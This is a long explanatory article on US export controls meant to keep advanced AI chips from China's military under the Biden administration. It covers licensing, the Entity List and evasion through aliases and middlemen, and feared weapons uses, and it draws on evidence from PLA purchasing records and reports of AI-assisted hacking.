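# US controls on China's access to advanced AI under the Biden administration, and the fear of its use in weapons

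## How US export controls work and why they were turned on AI

Between October 2022 and January 2025, US President Joe Biden's administration wrote a series of rules meant to keep China from getting the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Officials feared above all that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would use it to improve weapons and speed up military decisions. Software is easy to copy and hard to stop at a border, so the rules mostly restricted the advanced computer chips that AI needs and the machines that make them. Some later measures covered rented computing, AI models themselves and American investment in Chinese firms.

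The main legal instrument was the export control, a rule that requires a government license before certain goods, software or know-how may go abroad. Export controls have an uneven record. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to deny cutting-edge military technology to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules. The Biden rules were broader than other recent US chip controls on China, which had mostly singled out particular buyers. From October 2022, Chinese internet companies and weapons laboratories alike needed a license for the same chips.

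### Why AI depends on a few companies' chips

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that are set during training. A computer runs text or images through the model, measures the error in its output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every word fragment in the training data. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion fragments, so training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, one of the first AI chips that Washington barred from China, can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single A100 would therefore need about thirty years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would need about twelve days if they never had to wait for one another.

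Chips training a model together have to wait for one another because each needs the others' partial results before it can continue, so the speed of the connections between them matters as well as the speed of the chips. AI work consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into thousands of small calculations. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many of these at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few at a time. Answering one query with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but a service with millions of users repeats that work all day and needs a large stock of chips.

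Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, led the market in 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Nvidia alone accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Neither company owns the factories that make its chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips, and the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon come from ASML, a Dutch firm. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that the Netherlands does not let ASML sell its best models to China. Chip designers everywhere rely on software from three firms based in the United States: Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, which Siemens owns.

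This concentration gave Washington its leverage. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe the United States and a few democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs needed to make them. According to Allen, every advanced chip factory in the world depended critically on American technology. By 2021, China was spending more than $300 billion a year on imported chips, more than on any other import.

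### From a listed item to a refusal

An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have carried the code 3A090 since October 2022. The code and the destination determine whether a sale needs a license, though a suspect buyer or use can also trigger the requirement. Most sales to China have not needed one. The short briefing version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* put US exports to China in 2020 at $124.6 billion. Items on the control list made up $22.6 billion of that, and only $478 million worth required a license.

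When a sale requires a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, each agency recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, and disagreements go through a formal escalation process. BIS can check a buyer before granting a license and inspect the goods after delivery.

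Whether a license is granted depends heavily on the review policy for the item or the buyer. Under case-by-case review, the agencies weigh each sale on its facts. A presumption of denial means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Allen called the license requirement for AI chips, which carried this presumption, a ban in all but legal form.

The export control system has weaknesses. GAO found that BIS did not give the other agencies ready access to all its information about an application, and that it had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. The branch that reviews licenses and drafts regulations had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while its work on Russia and China grew. Inspections inside China also depend on Beijing's cooperation. Under the policy announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New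 Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a company would go on a warning list if its host government stalled a check for 60 days, and could go on a much harsher list after another 60 days.

The harsher list, the Entity List, names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a license. A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. The list identifies organizations by name and address, so its effectiveness depends on sellers recognizing a listed buyer.

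The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they never enter the United States. In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the rule to bring any firm in the world under US controls if it used American tools to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS has also enforced the rule outside the chip industry. In June 2026, it announced that the German manufacturer Bosch would pay $36 million for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates.

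### Military buyers behind civilian ones

For years, US policy toward China tried to distinguish military from civilian users. Until 2020, BIS waived the license requirement for many sensitive goods if the Chinese buyer put them to civilian use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes civilian technology and research available to its armed forces, undermined that distinction. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee 2025) describes the policy as a "whole-of-society approach" that joins industry, universities and defense programs. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found many private firms and civilian universities among the PLA's recent AI suppliers, nearly all of them free of US sanctions, but could not determine whether the policy had put them there. Whether or not it did, a licensing officer may learn little from the name on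 an application about who will use the chips.

Allen's main example of the old approach failing is Intel. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military institution, used tens of thousands of Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators (companion chips that handle heavy parallel arithmetic) to build Tianhe-2, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013. In August 2014, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship these parts for such projects, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel applied for one and the government refused, as the company confirmed in Space Daily's *No Deal Intel Can't Sell Chips to China Over US Nuclear Fears*.

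In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three national supercomputing centers on the Entity List because Tianhe-2 and an older supercomputer were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explained that the public got no advance notice because it would tempt the targets to stock up, or to set up new aliases and change addresses.

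Four years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) reported that NUDT had kept procuring goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, from four addresses not on the list. BIS added the alias and the addresses, and replaced case-by-case license review with a presumption of denial. The controls did not stop every sale, and in July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty in a case over chip design software it had sold to NUDT between 2015 and 2021.

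Allen also wrote that shell companies had kept NUDT supplied, and that the supercomputers it built after the ban still ran on the latest forbidden Xeons. The alias and the Cadence case make this plausible, but the claim about newer Xeons is his, and the public record of the best-documented machine is more mixed. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will Use Proprietary Accelerator and Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reported that NUDT's upgrade of Tianhe-2 still used Intel processors, but from a generation that predates the ban. NUDT had replaced the Xeon Phi with the Matrix-2000, an accelerator that it had designed itself, and the new version's peak speed was roughly double that of the old one. The American computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who attended the presentation, wrote that NUDT had needed about two years for the replacement and had roughly matched Intel's then-current accelerator. NUDT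 said the chip came from a Chinese factory but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

The 2015 block fell short in two ways. Some chips still got through, and the obvious remedy was a wider ban, because a shell company is of little use when no buyer in the country can get the chip without a license. But where the block worked, it pushed a capable laboratory to build a substitute, and a wider ban would give many more Chinese organizations the same reason to do so. American chip firms have long made a version of this argument, warning that controls reduce their sales and encourage China to develop its own industry.

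The China Academy of Engineering Physics, a nuclear weapons institute, is a similar case to NUDT. It has been on the list since 1997, but its own research papers showed it using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Tom's Hardware summarized in *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*. These were ordinary commercial parts sold on the open market, and a control on a single buyer is unlikely to stop such purchases.

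A listed laboratory could also get chips through a company that was not on the list, as one did through Phytium, a chip designer in Tianjin. According to a *Washington Post* investigation, republished as University of Colorado Boulder's *CNSI director weighs in on China's use of supercomputers* (2021), Phytium presented itself as a commercial company and designed its processors with American software. TSMC made them in Taiwan, and they ended up in a supercomputer at a military aerodynamics center that had been on the Entity List since 1999. Phytium had assured its Taiwanese contractor in a signed agreement that the chips were not for military use. The trade was legal until April 2021, when the Biden administration listed Phytium and six other supercomputing organizations. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce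 Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the department would use "the full extent of its authorities" against China's military modernization, which at that point still meant adding names to a list. Analysts told the *Post* that the listings would be evaded unless Washington also restricted China's access to foreign factories that use American tools.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

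Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the change of aim public in a speech on September 16, 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said that the United States had worked on a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He rejected that approach for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He pointed to the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He argued that export controls could hurt an adversary and wear down its capabilities over time, as well as prevent harmful sales.

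Under the sliding scale, the US let a chip be exported once American firms had moved far enough beyond it, so the level of chip China could buy rose with the state of the art. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, the US has no reason to let that level rise.

Three weeks later, on October 7, BIS issued controls that covered all of China. The existing controls generally applied only when an American knew of a forbidden use, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said they had lost force partly because military-civil fusion made such uses harder to recognize. The new rule required a license to sell advanced AI chips to any Chinese buyer, with a presumption of denial for most applications. Allen thought the administration had given up trying to trade with China's companies while refusing its army. He also thought the rule answered the objection about homegrown substitutes,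 since it restricted China's access to the design software, foreign factories and manufacturing equipment it would need to produce them.

Military-civil fusion and Sullivan's doctrine support the ban for different reasons, and much of the later dispute is about whether the US meant to hold back China's civilian companies. The concern about military-civil fusion is that military buyers hide behind civilian ones, which makes harm to civilian companies a regrettable side effect. Sullivan's doctrine, however, seeks the largest possible lead in a technology he himself called a source of economic growth, so holding those companies back is part of the purpose. US officials have defended the controls on national security grounds. Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry well before Sullivan's speech. After the listings of April 2021, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian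 accused Washington of abusing its power to preserve a "technological monopoly" and predicted that the pressure would only strengthen China's determination to innovate on its own.

The administration kept adding to the October 2022 controls until its last days in office.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Revised controls on chips and equipment |
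| January 2024 | Proposed identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies |
| October 2024 | Final Treasury rule on US investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, and due diligence rule for chip factories |

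## The weapons uses that officials feared

BIS gave military reasons for its October 2022 controls, and also cited human rights because Chinese authorities use AI to track citizens. By January 2025, US officials had described four ways advanced computing could lead to more dangerous weapons. Engineers could simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight on supercomputers. Armed forces could use AI to find targets, plan operations and run uncrewed weapons. AI models could help attackers break into computer networks, and they could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The strength of the evidence for these fears varies considerably, as does the amount of advanced computing each use would take.

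### Simulating explosions and missile flight

A program that simulates a weapon divides the weapon and its surroundings into a grid of small cells. It calculates how pressure, temperature and motion change in each cell over one very short time step after another. Smaller cells make the result more accurate but require much more computation. If engineers halve the width of every cell, a three-dimensional grid has eight times as many cells. The time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the computer does about sixteen times as much work.

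China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, so its designers depend heavily on calculation to judge whether a warhead would work. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2022 that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced missiles. It also cited an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. In its February 2024 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) judged that China had probably finished more than 300 new silos for intercontinental missiles. But a bigger arsenal is poor evidence of better simulation, because a country can build more warheads of a design it already trusts.

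The worry dated back to at least the 1990s. According to the news site Domino Theory, a House of Representatives investigation late that decade found that foreign weapons programs had used American supercomputers. It cited reports that China had bought hundreds of them for weapons work, and that the US government did not know where they were or how they were being used. The public evidence that China designed its JH-7 fighter-bomber on an American supercomputer is still circumstantial.

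The clearest public example is a more recent supercomputer, which ran on Phytium's processors at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military institute in Sichuan. When Raimondo announced the U.S. Department of Commerce's April 2021 listings, she called supercomputing vital to developing "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons".

A hypersonic weapons program would want a supercomputer because engineers have to compare hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, and testing them all physically would cost too much and take too long, according to a *Washington Post* investigation. Iain Boyd, who directs a national security center at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the *Post* that the work could take a decade without supercomputers. Mark Lewis, a former Pentagon research director, said the military appeal of hypersonic missiles is that they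 could reach an American ship or air base in the Pacific in minutes, while a conventional cruise missile might need an hour or two.

The aerodynamics center has 18 wind tunnels and is run by a major general, though its website shows him in civilian clothes. Phytium's military ties were almost as close. A state electronics company, the Tianjin city government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin founded Phytium in August 2014. The supercomputing center is run by NUDT, the military university that built Tianhe-2. BIS listed NUDT and the supercomputing center six months after Phytium's founding, but it didn't list Phytium for another six years, so the company could keep buying design software from Cadence and Synopsys.

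In May 2016 the aerodynamics center unveiled a petascale computer, capable of about a quadrillion calculations a second. Its scientists reported in papers published in 2018 and 2019 that they had run their calculations on Phytium's chips. Those papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. Former US officials and Western analysts, many of them speaking anonymously, made the link to missiles. TSMC, which manufactured the chips, said it knew of no TSMC product destined for military use. The link to missiles is still a reasonable inference, given what the center does.

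Phytium is a poor example of the later policy because it sold general-purpose processors for servers and personal computers, which the October 2022 limits on AI chips would not have covered. The United States restricted it through the Entity List instead. Alchip, the Taiwanese firm that prepared Phytium's designs for TSMC's factories, halted all planned production for a customer that had brought in about 39 percent of its revenue the year before, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Feng and Pan (2021), in the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, reported that TSMC had stopped taking new orders, which left Phytium to supply its server products from a stockpile. Experts told them that the listings could hurt China's supercomputers but might not do much to its military technology. China had already fielded a hypersonic missile before the United States had one in service.

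Better evidence of what runs on these machines may exist. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, a 2026 CNN story by Yee, described an offer to sell more than ten petabytes of stolen data, allegedly including missile schematics and classified defense documents. Experts believed that the data came from the Tianjin center, which serves more than 6,000 clients. The theft remains unverified, but if the files are genuine, they would show far more directly than the scientific papers do that Chinese weapons designers use the country's civilian supercomputing centers.

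### Finding targets and running uncrewed weapons

Modern armed forces collect more images and signals than their staff can review. An AI model can mark probable ships, radars or missile launchers in pictures from satellites and drones. Other programs can combine several reports of the same object, suggest which unit should attack it and work out how to keep that unit supplied. Officers who trust the suggestions can act much sooner. AI on board an uncrewed weapon can also steer it and recognize targets when jamming cuts the radio link to its human operator.

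BIS wrote in 2022 that China was already using advanced computing to make its military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also cited cognitive electronic warfare, in which software analyzes an unfamiliar radar or radio signal and works out how to jam it, instead of looking the signal up in a stored library. BIS did not name any particular Chinese system when it gave these reasons.

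Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the PLA's science and technology commission, said in 2017 that AI would lead to "a profound revolution in military affairs", according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023). The U.S. commission, which advises Congress, thought China had made rapid progress in military AI by drawing on commercial advances. It also thought, based on Chinese investment and purchasing, that the PLA wanted AI-enabled weapons to counter particular American strengths and exploit particular weaknesses.

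In its 2024 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that the PLA was deploying new technology to handle information at "machine speed", but described the PLA only as "researching" AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems. Calcalist reported that Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, filed a patent in 2025 on using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions against small, slow aircraft. The filing shows that researchers are interested in the idea, which may be years from becoming a working weapon. Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons.

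### Whether weapons need advanced chips

Most weapons in service run on chips that are old by commercial standards. Weapons take years to develop and may stay in use for decades, and their parts have to survive heat, shock and vibration, so designers prefer components with a long record. The United States designed most of its current nuclear warheads before 1990, on computers far slower than a single modern chip. Sullivan cited Russia's use of dishwasher chips in military equipment to argue that sanctions hurt, but it also shows that an army can do a lot with ordinary parts.

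In 2024, a Chinese team from Dalian University of Technology and the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute used Nvidia's Jetson TX2i to boost the performance of a scramjet, the type of engine that powers some hypersonic weapons, according to Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance*. Washington wanted to keep American AI chips out of such weapons research, but the TX2i is a small module for robots and industrial machines, which a limit on data-center chips does not cover. It performs little more than a trillion operations a second, less than a hundredth of the speed of the A100 that Washington had barred. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* called the TX2i low-cost and pointed out that such weapons can operate with different types of chips.

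The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which generally favored tougher controls, likewise found that China was already a world leader in missile and space technology and that tighter American export controls were unlikely to affect its future innovation in those fields.

Defenders of the controls reply that engineers need most of their computing before the weapon exists, when they compare designs or train the software. A drone may carry a small model on a cheap chip, but its developers may have trained that model, or a larger one from which they derived it, on thousands of advanced chips. BIS also argued that the weapons themselves would come to need better parts. It cited a new transistor design that lets chips run 50 percent faster and naturally resists radiation, which makes it attractive for military satellites.

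Another objection is that simulating an explosion requires more precise arithmetic than training a language model. A physics simulation adds up many small changes, and rounding errors can build up until they spoil the result. Programmers therefore usually use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Language models tolerate numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 20 trillion on 64-bit ones. BIS's limits are based on a chip's highest score, which on AI chips comes from the less precise arithmetic, so a processor built mainly for simulation, such as NUDT's homemade Matrix-2000, can fall below them.

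BIS had partly anticipated this. Its October 2022 rule included a separate control on goods meant for supercomputers in China, regardless of the speed of the individual chip. AI and simulation are also increasingly used together. Engineers can train an AI model on past simulation results, then use it to estimate in seconds what a full simulation would take hours to calculate. This lets them try many shapes and run full simulations only on the best few. That work does suit AI chips, though there is little public evidence of how much Chinese weapons designers have gained from it.

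The case for restricting AI chips was fairly weak for missiles and warheads, because China was already good at building them and the simulations could run on other hardware. It was stronger for military uses that depend on training large models.

### From supercomputers to AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to focus more on AI models. In 2022, it had treated AI as one of several uses for fast computers, alongside the calculations that weapons designers had been doing for decades. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, BIS (2023) called "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" particularly problematic. A foundation model is a large model, such as those behind chatbots, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. "Dual-use" means having both military and civilian value. BIS argued that such models could improve both the design and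 the use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons.

BIS also gave a longer list of ways the PLA might use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The list included uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition, precise guidance for hypersonic weapons, better battlefield awareness and cyberattacks. BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models, so it widened the limits to cover them.

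Little public intelligence supported this change. BIS quoted the U.S. intelligence agencies' 2023 assessment that China was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis, which "could expand beyond domestic use". The agencies' 2024 assessment linked the same improvement to intelligence operations rather than warhead design.

The emphasis shifted again in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS still listed military applications first among the dangers, but it now wrote at more length about laypeople, whom AI could help to write code or use scientific tools that had once required special skills. It warned that models could make it easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyber operations. The White House named weapons of mass destruction, cyber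 operations and human rights abuses in its summary, but left out battlefield uses. It asserted that countries of concern were already using AI, including American AI, in these ways, but gave no example.

All three rules mention weapons of mass destruction, but the weapons of most concern changed. In 2022 BIS was thinking mainly of China's nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. By 2025 its example was a non-expert making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person could live anywhere and would need a finished model rather than a large stock of chips, which helps explain why the 2025 rule covered the whole world and, for the first time, the weights of some models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as reported in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as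 Biden Exits* (2025).

BIS attributed its warning about non-experts to the intelligence agencies' February 2024 assessment, but the warning does not appear in the public version. The agencies wrote there that advances in AI could have unintended consequences, including "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons". They discussed biological threats separately, attributing them to progress in biotechnology without mentioning AI. BIS also cited a Department of Homeland Security report, which gave the warning firmer support.

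Cyber operations came last on the 2023 list, but by 2025 they had become one of the main reasons for the controls. An attacker has to find a weakness in an organization's network, gain a foothold, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable before anyone notices. Few people can do this well, and each stage takes them time. A model that handled some of the stages would let a government attack more targets with the same staff.

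The U.S. Intelligence Community already considered China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. It expected that if Beijing believed a major war was close, it would consider attacking US infrastructure and military assets to slow decisions in Washington, cause panic and interfere with troop movements. The agencies did not connect these possible attacks with AI.

### Help with chemical and biological weapons

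Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security to study this risk. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it in June, according to MeriTalk. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that it had concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because AI was further along in those sciences and because the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

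Anyone who wants a chemical or biological weapon has to choose an agent, learn how to make it, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and find a way to deliver the result. AI can help most with the parts that require knowledge. A chatbot can explain published science and suggest why an experiment failed, help that an untrained person would otherwise need from an expert. Specialized models help scientists design new molecules and understand how toxins and proteins interact.

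The Department of Homeland Security warned that wide access to AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making it easier to plan and carry out attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the department had also found high failure rates, invented answers and doubtful data in some current chemical and biological models, but expected further development to make them more accurate.

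Access to a laboratory also remained an obstacle, but the Department of Homeland Security worried that cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely on automated equipment, were an exception. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported the department's concern that someone could use one to develop weapons components unnoticed. The department recommended closer oversight of these labs and guidance on keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of the training data for public models. It also wanted developers to protect their model weights from theft by governments and private groups.

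Callahan told Nover that she had become "more sanguine" after studying the subject. She said it was still early, developers were cooperating, and "the physical creation of these threats remains hard."

It is hard to justify controls on China with this concern, because China has its own weapons scientists. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that China probably already had capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare. A model that turns a beginner into a competent technician does little for a government that already employs many of them. Amateurs and terrorists might benefit more, but they would not be buying data centers.

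Officials had some answers. Callahan expected barriers to fall "for all actors", and an expert might well use a model to search through many candidate molecules or to get help outside their own specialty. A Chinese organization that trained or stole a dangerous model could also do harm without building a weapon, by publishing the weights for anyone to use. Axios reported that many national security officials were worried about open models at the time, although Callahan was more concerned about what a model had learned than about whether its weights were public. The intelligence agencies expected terrorists to stay interested in chemical, biological and radioactive attacks. These are good reasons to guard model weights and dangerous data, but weaker reasons to refuse chips to every company in China.

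### What models have since been able to do

In 2023 and 2024, warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks were mostly forecasts, but models have since become capable of such attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

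The account comes from Anthropic itself, which did not name the targets. The company also found that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

The point about experts and amateurs matters less for hacking than for biology. A government with good hackers gains a great deal if it can attack many networks at once, and it does not have to manufacture anything. But limits on chip sales to China would not have stopped this campaign, because the hackers used an American company's model over the internet.

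The evidence on biological assistance is more mixed. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) posed questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 got about 44 percent right, while expert virologists got about 22 percent right in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in February 2026, gave 153 beginners a series of hands-on laboratory tasks relevant to virology. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core series, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit.

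That fits Callahan's view that the physical work is the hard part. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Developers have also treated the risk as serious. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted such a weapon. The trial also measured only beginners, and how much a trained weapons scientist would gain matters more for controls on China.

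## What Chinese military purchasing records show

US officials published little evidence that the PLA was using American chips for AI. Researchers and journalists have since looked for evidence in the notices that Chinese military units, defense companies and universities post when they buy equipment. A buyer first publishes a tender, which describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. An award notice then names the winner and usually gives the price. Some buyers openly describe military uses in these notices. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul thought the PLA published so much detail partly to attract commercial companies from outside the traditional defense industry (*China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET, 2026).

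### Purchases before the country-wide controls

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in 2022, covered 66,000 purchase records from military units and state-owned defense companies in 2020. It identified 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx. CSET found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

Ninety-seven chips is a small number for an army. The more useful finding was that the PLA bought them through Chinese middlemen. None of the seven vendors that CSET identified was on a US blacklist, and probably none of the chips needed a license. CSET compared a crackdown on individual vendors to "whack-a-mole" and recommended limits based on a chip's technical features. It also warned that an AI chip embargo on all of China would alienate US partners and endanger the American chip industry. In October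 2022 BIS set limits based on chip performance, as recommended, but applied them to every buyer in China despite CSET's warning.

The *Wall Street Journal* also used purchasing records to investigate the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the nuclear weapons institute blacklisted in 1997. *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023) reported that the academy had bought American chips at least a dozen times since 2020. In June 2020 the Commerce Department added ten of the academy's affiliates and 17 of its aliases to the Entity List. Five months later the academy put out a tender for computers with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Small Chinese companies filled most of its orders. Many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modeling nuclear explosions.

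Lin and Strumpf also found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts told them that at least seven described work that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of those seven concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off tiny fusion reactions. Weapons scientists use the results to refine their computer codes without testing a bomb.

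These purchases provide little evidence about the most advanced AI chips. Most were mass-market products, and one of the fusion papers described a graphics card made for gamers. The best chips in the November 2020 tender were four Nvidia V100s, which fell below the limits that BIS set two years later.

### Requests for restricted chips

The largest search for specific chips is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 through 2025. More than 540 of them named a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records and its faster successor, the H100, in 58. The A800 and H800, versions of these chips that Nvidia modified to stay within the 2022 limits, appeared in 70 and 17 records, respectively.

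These totals include both permitted and forbidden trade. Most Chinese buyers could get the A100 legally until the fall of 2022, and WireScreen's 70 records for the A800 date from the year or so when Nvidia could still sell it to China. But Washington barred the H100 from China just as Nvidia was starting to ship it, so nearly all of the 58 requests for that chip must have come after the ban.

The buyers included the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and electronic spying. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100 chips that could run a program called hashcat, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Websites normally store passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse, so hashcat scrambles huge numbers of guesses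 until one matches. The request is good evidence that the unit was interested in breaking into accounts, although ordinary gaming cards also crack passwords well.

WireScreen identified 374 companies behind the purchases. Some were large, publicly traded distributors. Others were one-person firms that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer, and some had switched from food trading to selling GPUs in a day. Military units often asked for American chips inside a server from an approved Chinese brand, so that the purchase looked domestic. NUDT awarded the biggest contract, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 machines.

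Military buyers can also rent computing power. The PLA's logistics force awarded a 20 million yuan contract for GPU time to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing by the hour. The chips stay in a commercial data center and the military sends its calculations there, so there is no shipment to intercept.

### Universities with military ties

Much of the recent evidence concerns universities. In July 2026, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, released *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, which covered contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million. In an earlier project with the *New York Times*, C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that had bought restricted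 Nvidia chips since October 2022.

The 56 chips are evidence that chips get past the controls, but weaker evidence that those chips help the PLA. The stated purposes in C4ADS's examples include medical AI, a "smart classroom" and the remote control of a container terminal. The container project belonged to Shanghai Maritime University, whose military connection was having supplied a design institute owned by the state shipbuilder. That purchase was still a tender when C4ADS recorded it.

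Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, is a much stronger example. It has been on the Entity List since 2001 and is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported that the university's management school bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The H200 is a more powerful chip that the Trump administration had begun to allow into China that January, but not for blacklisted buyers.

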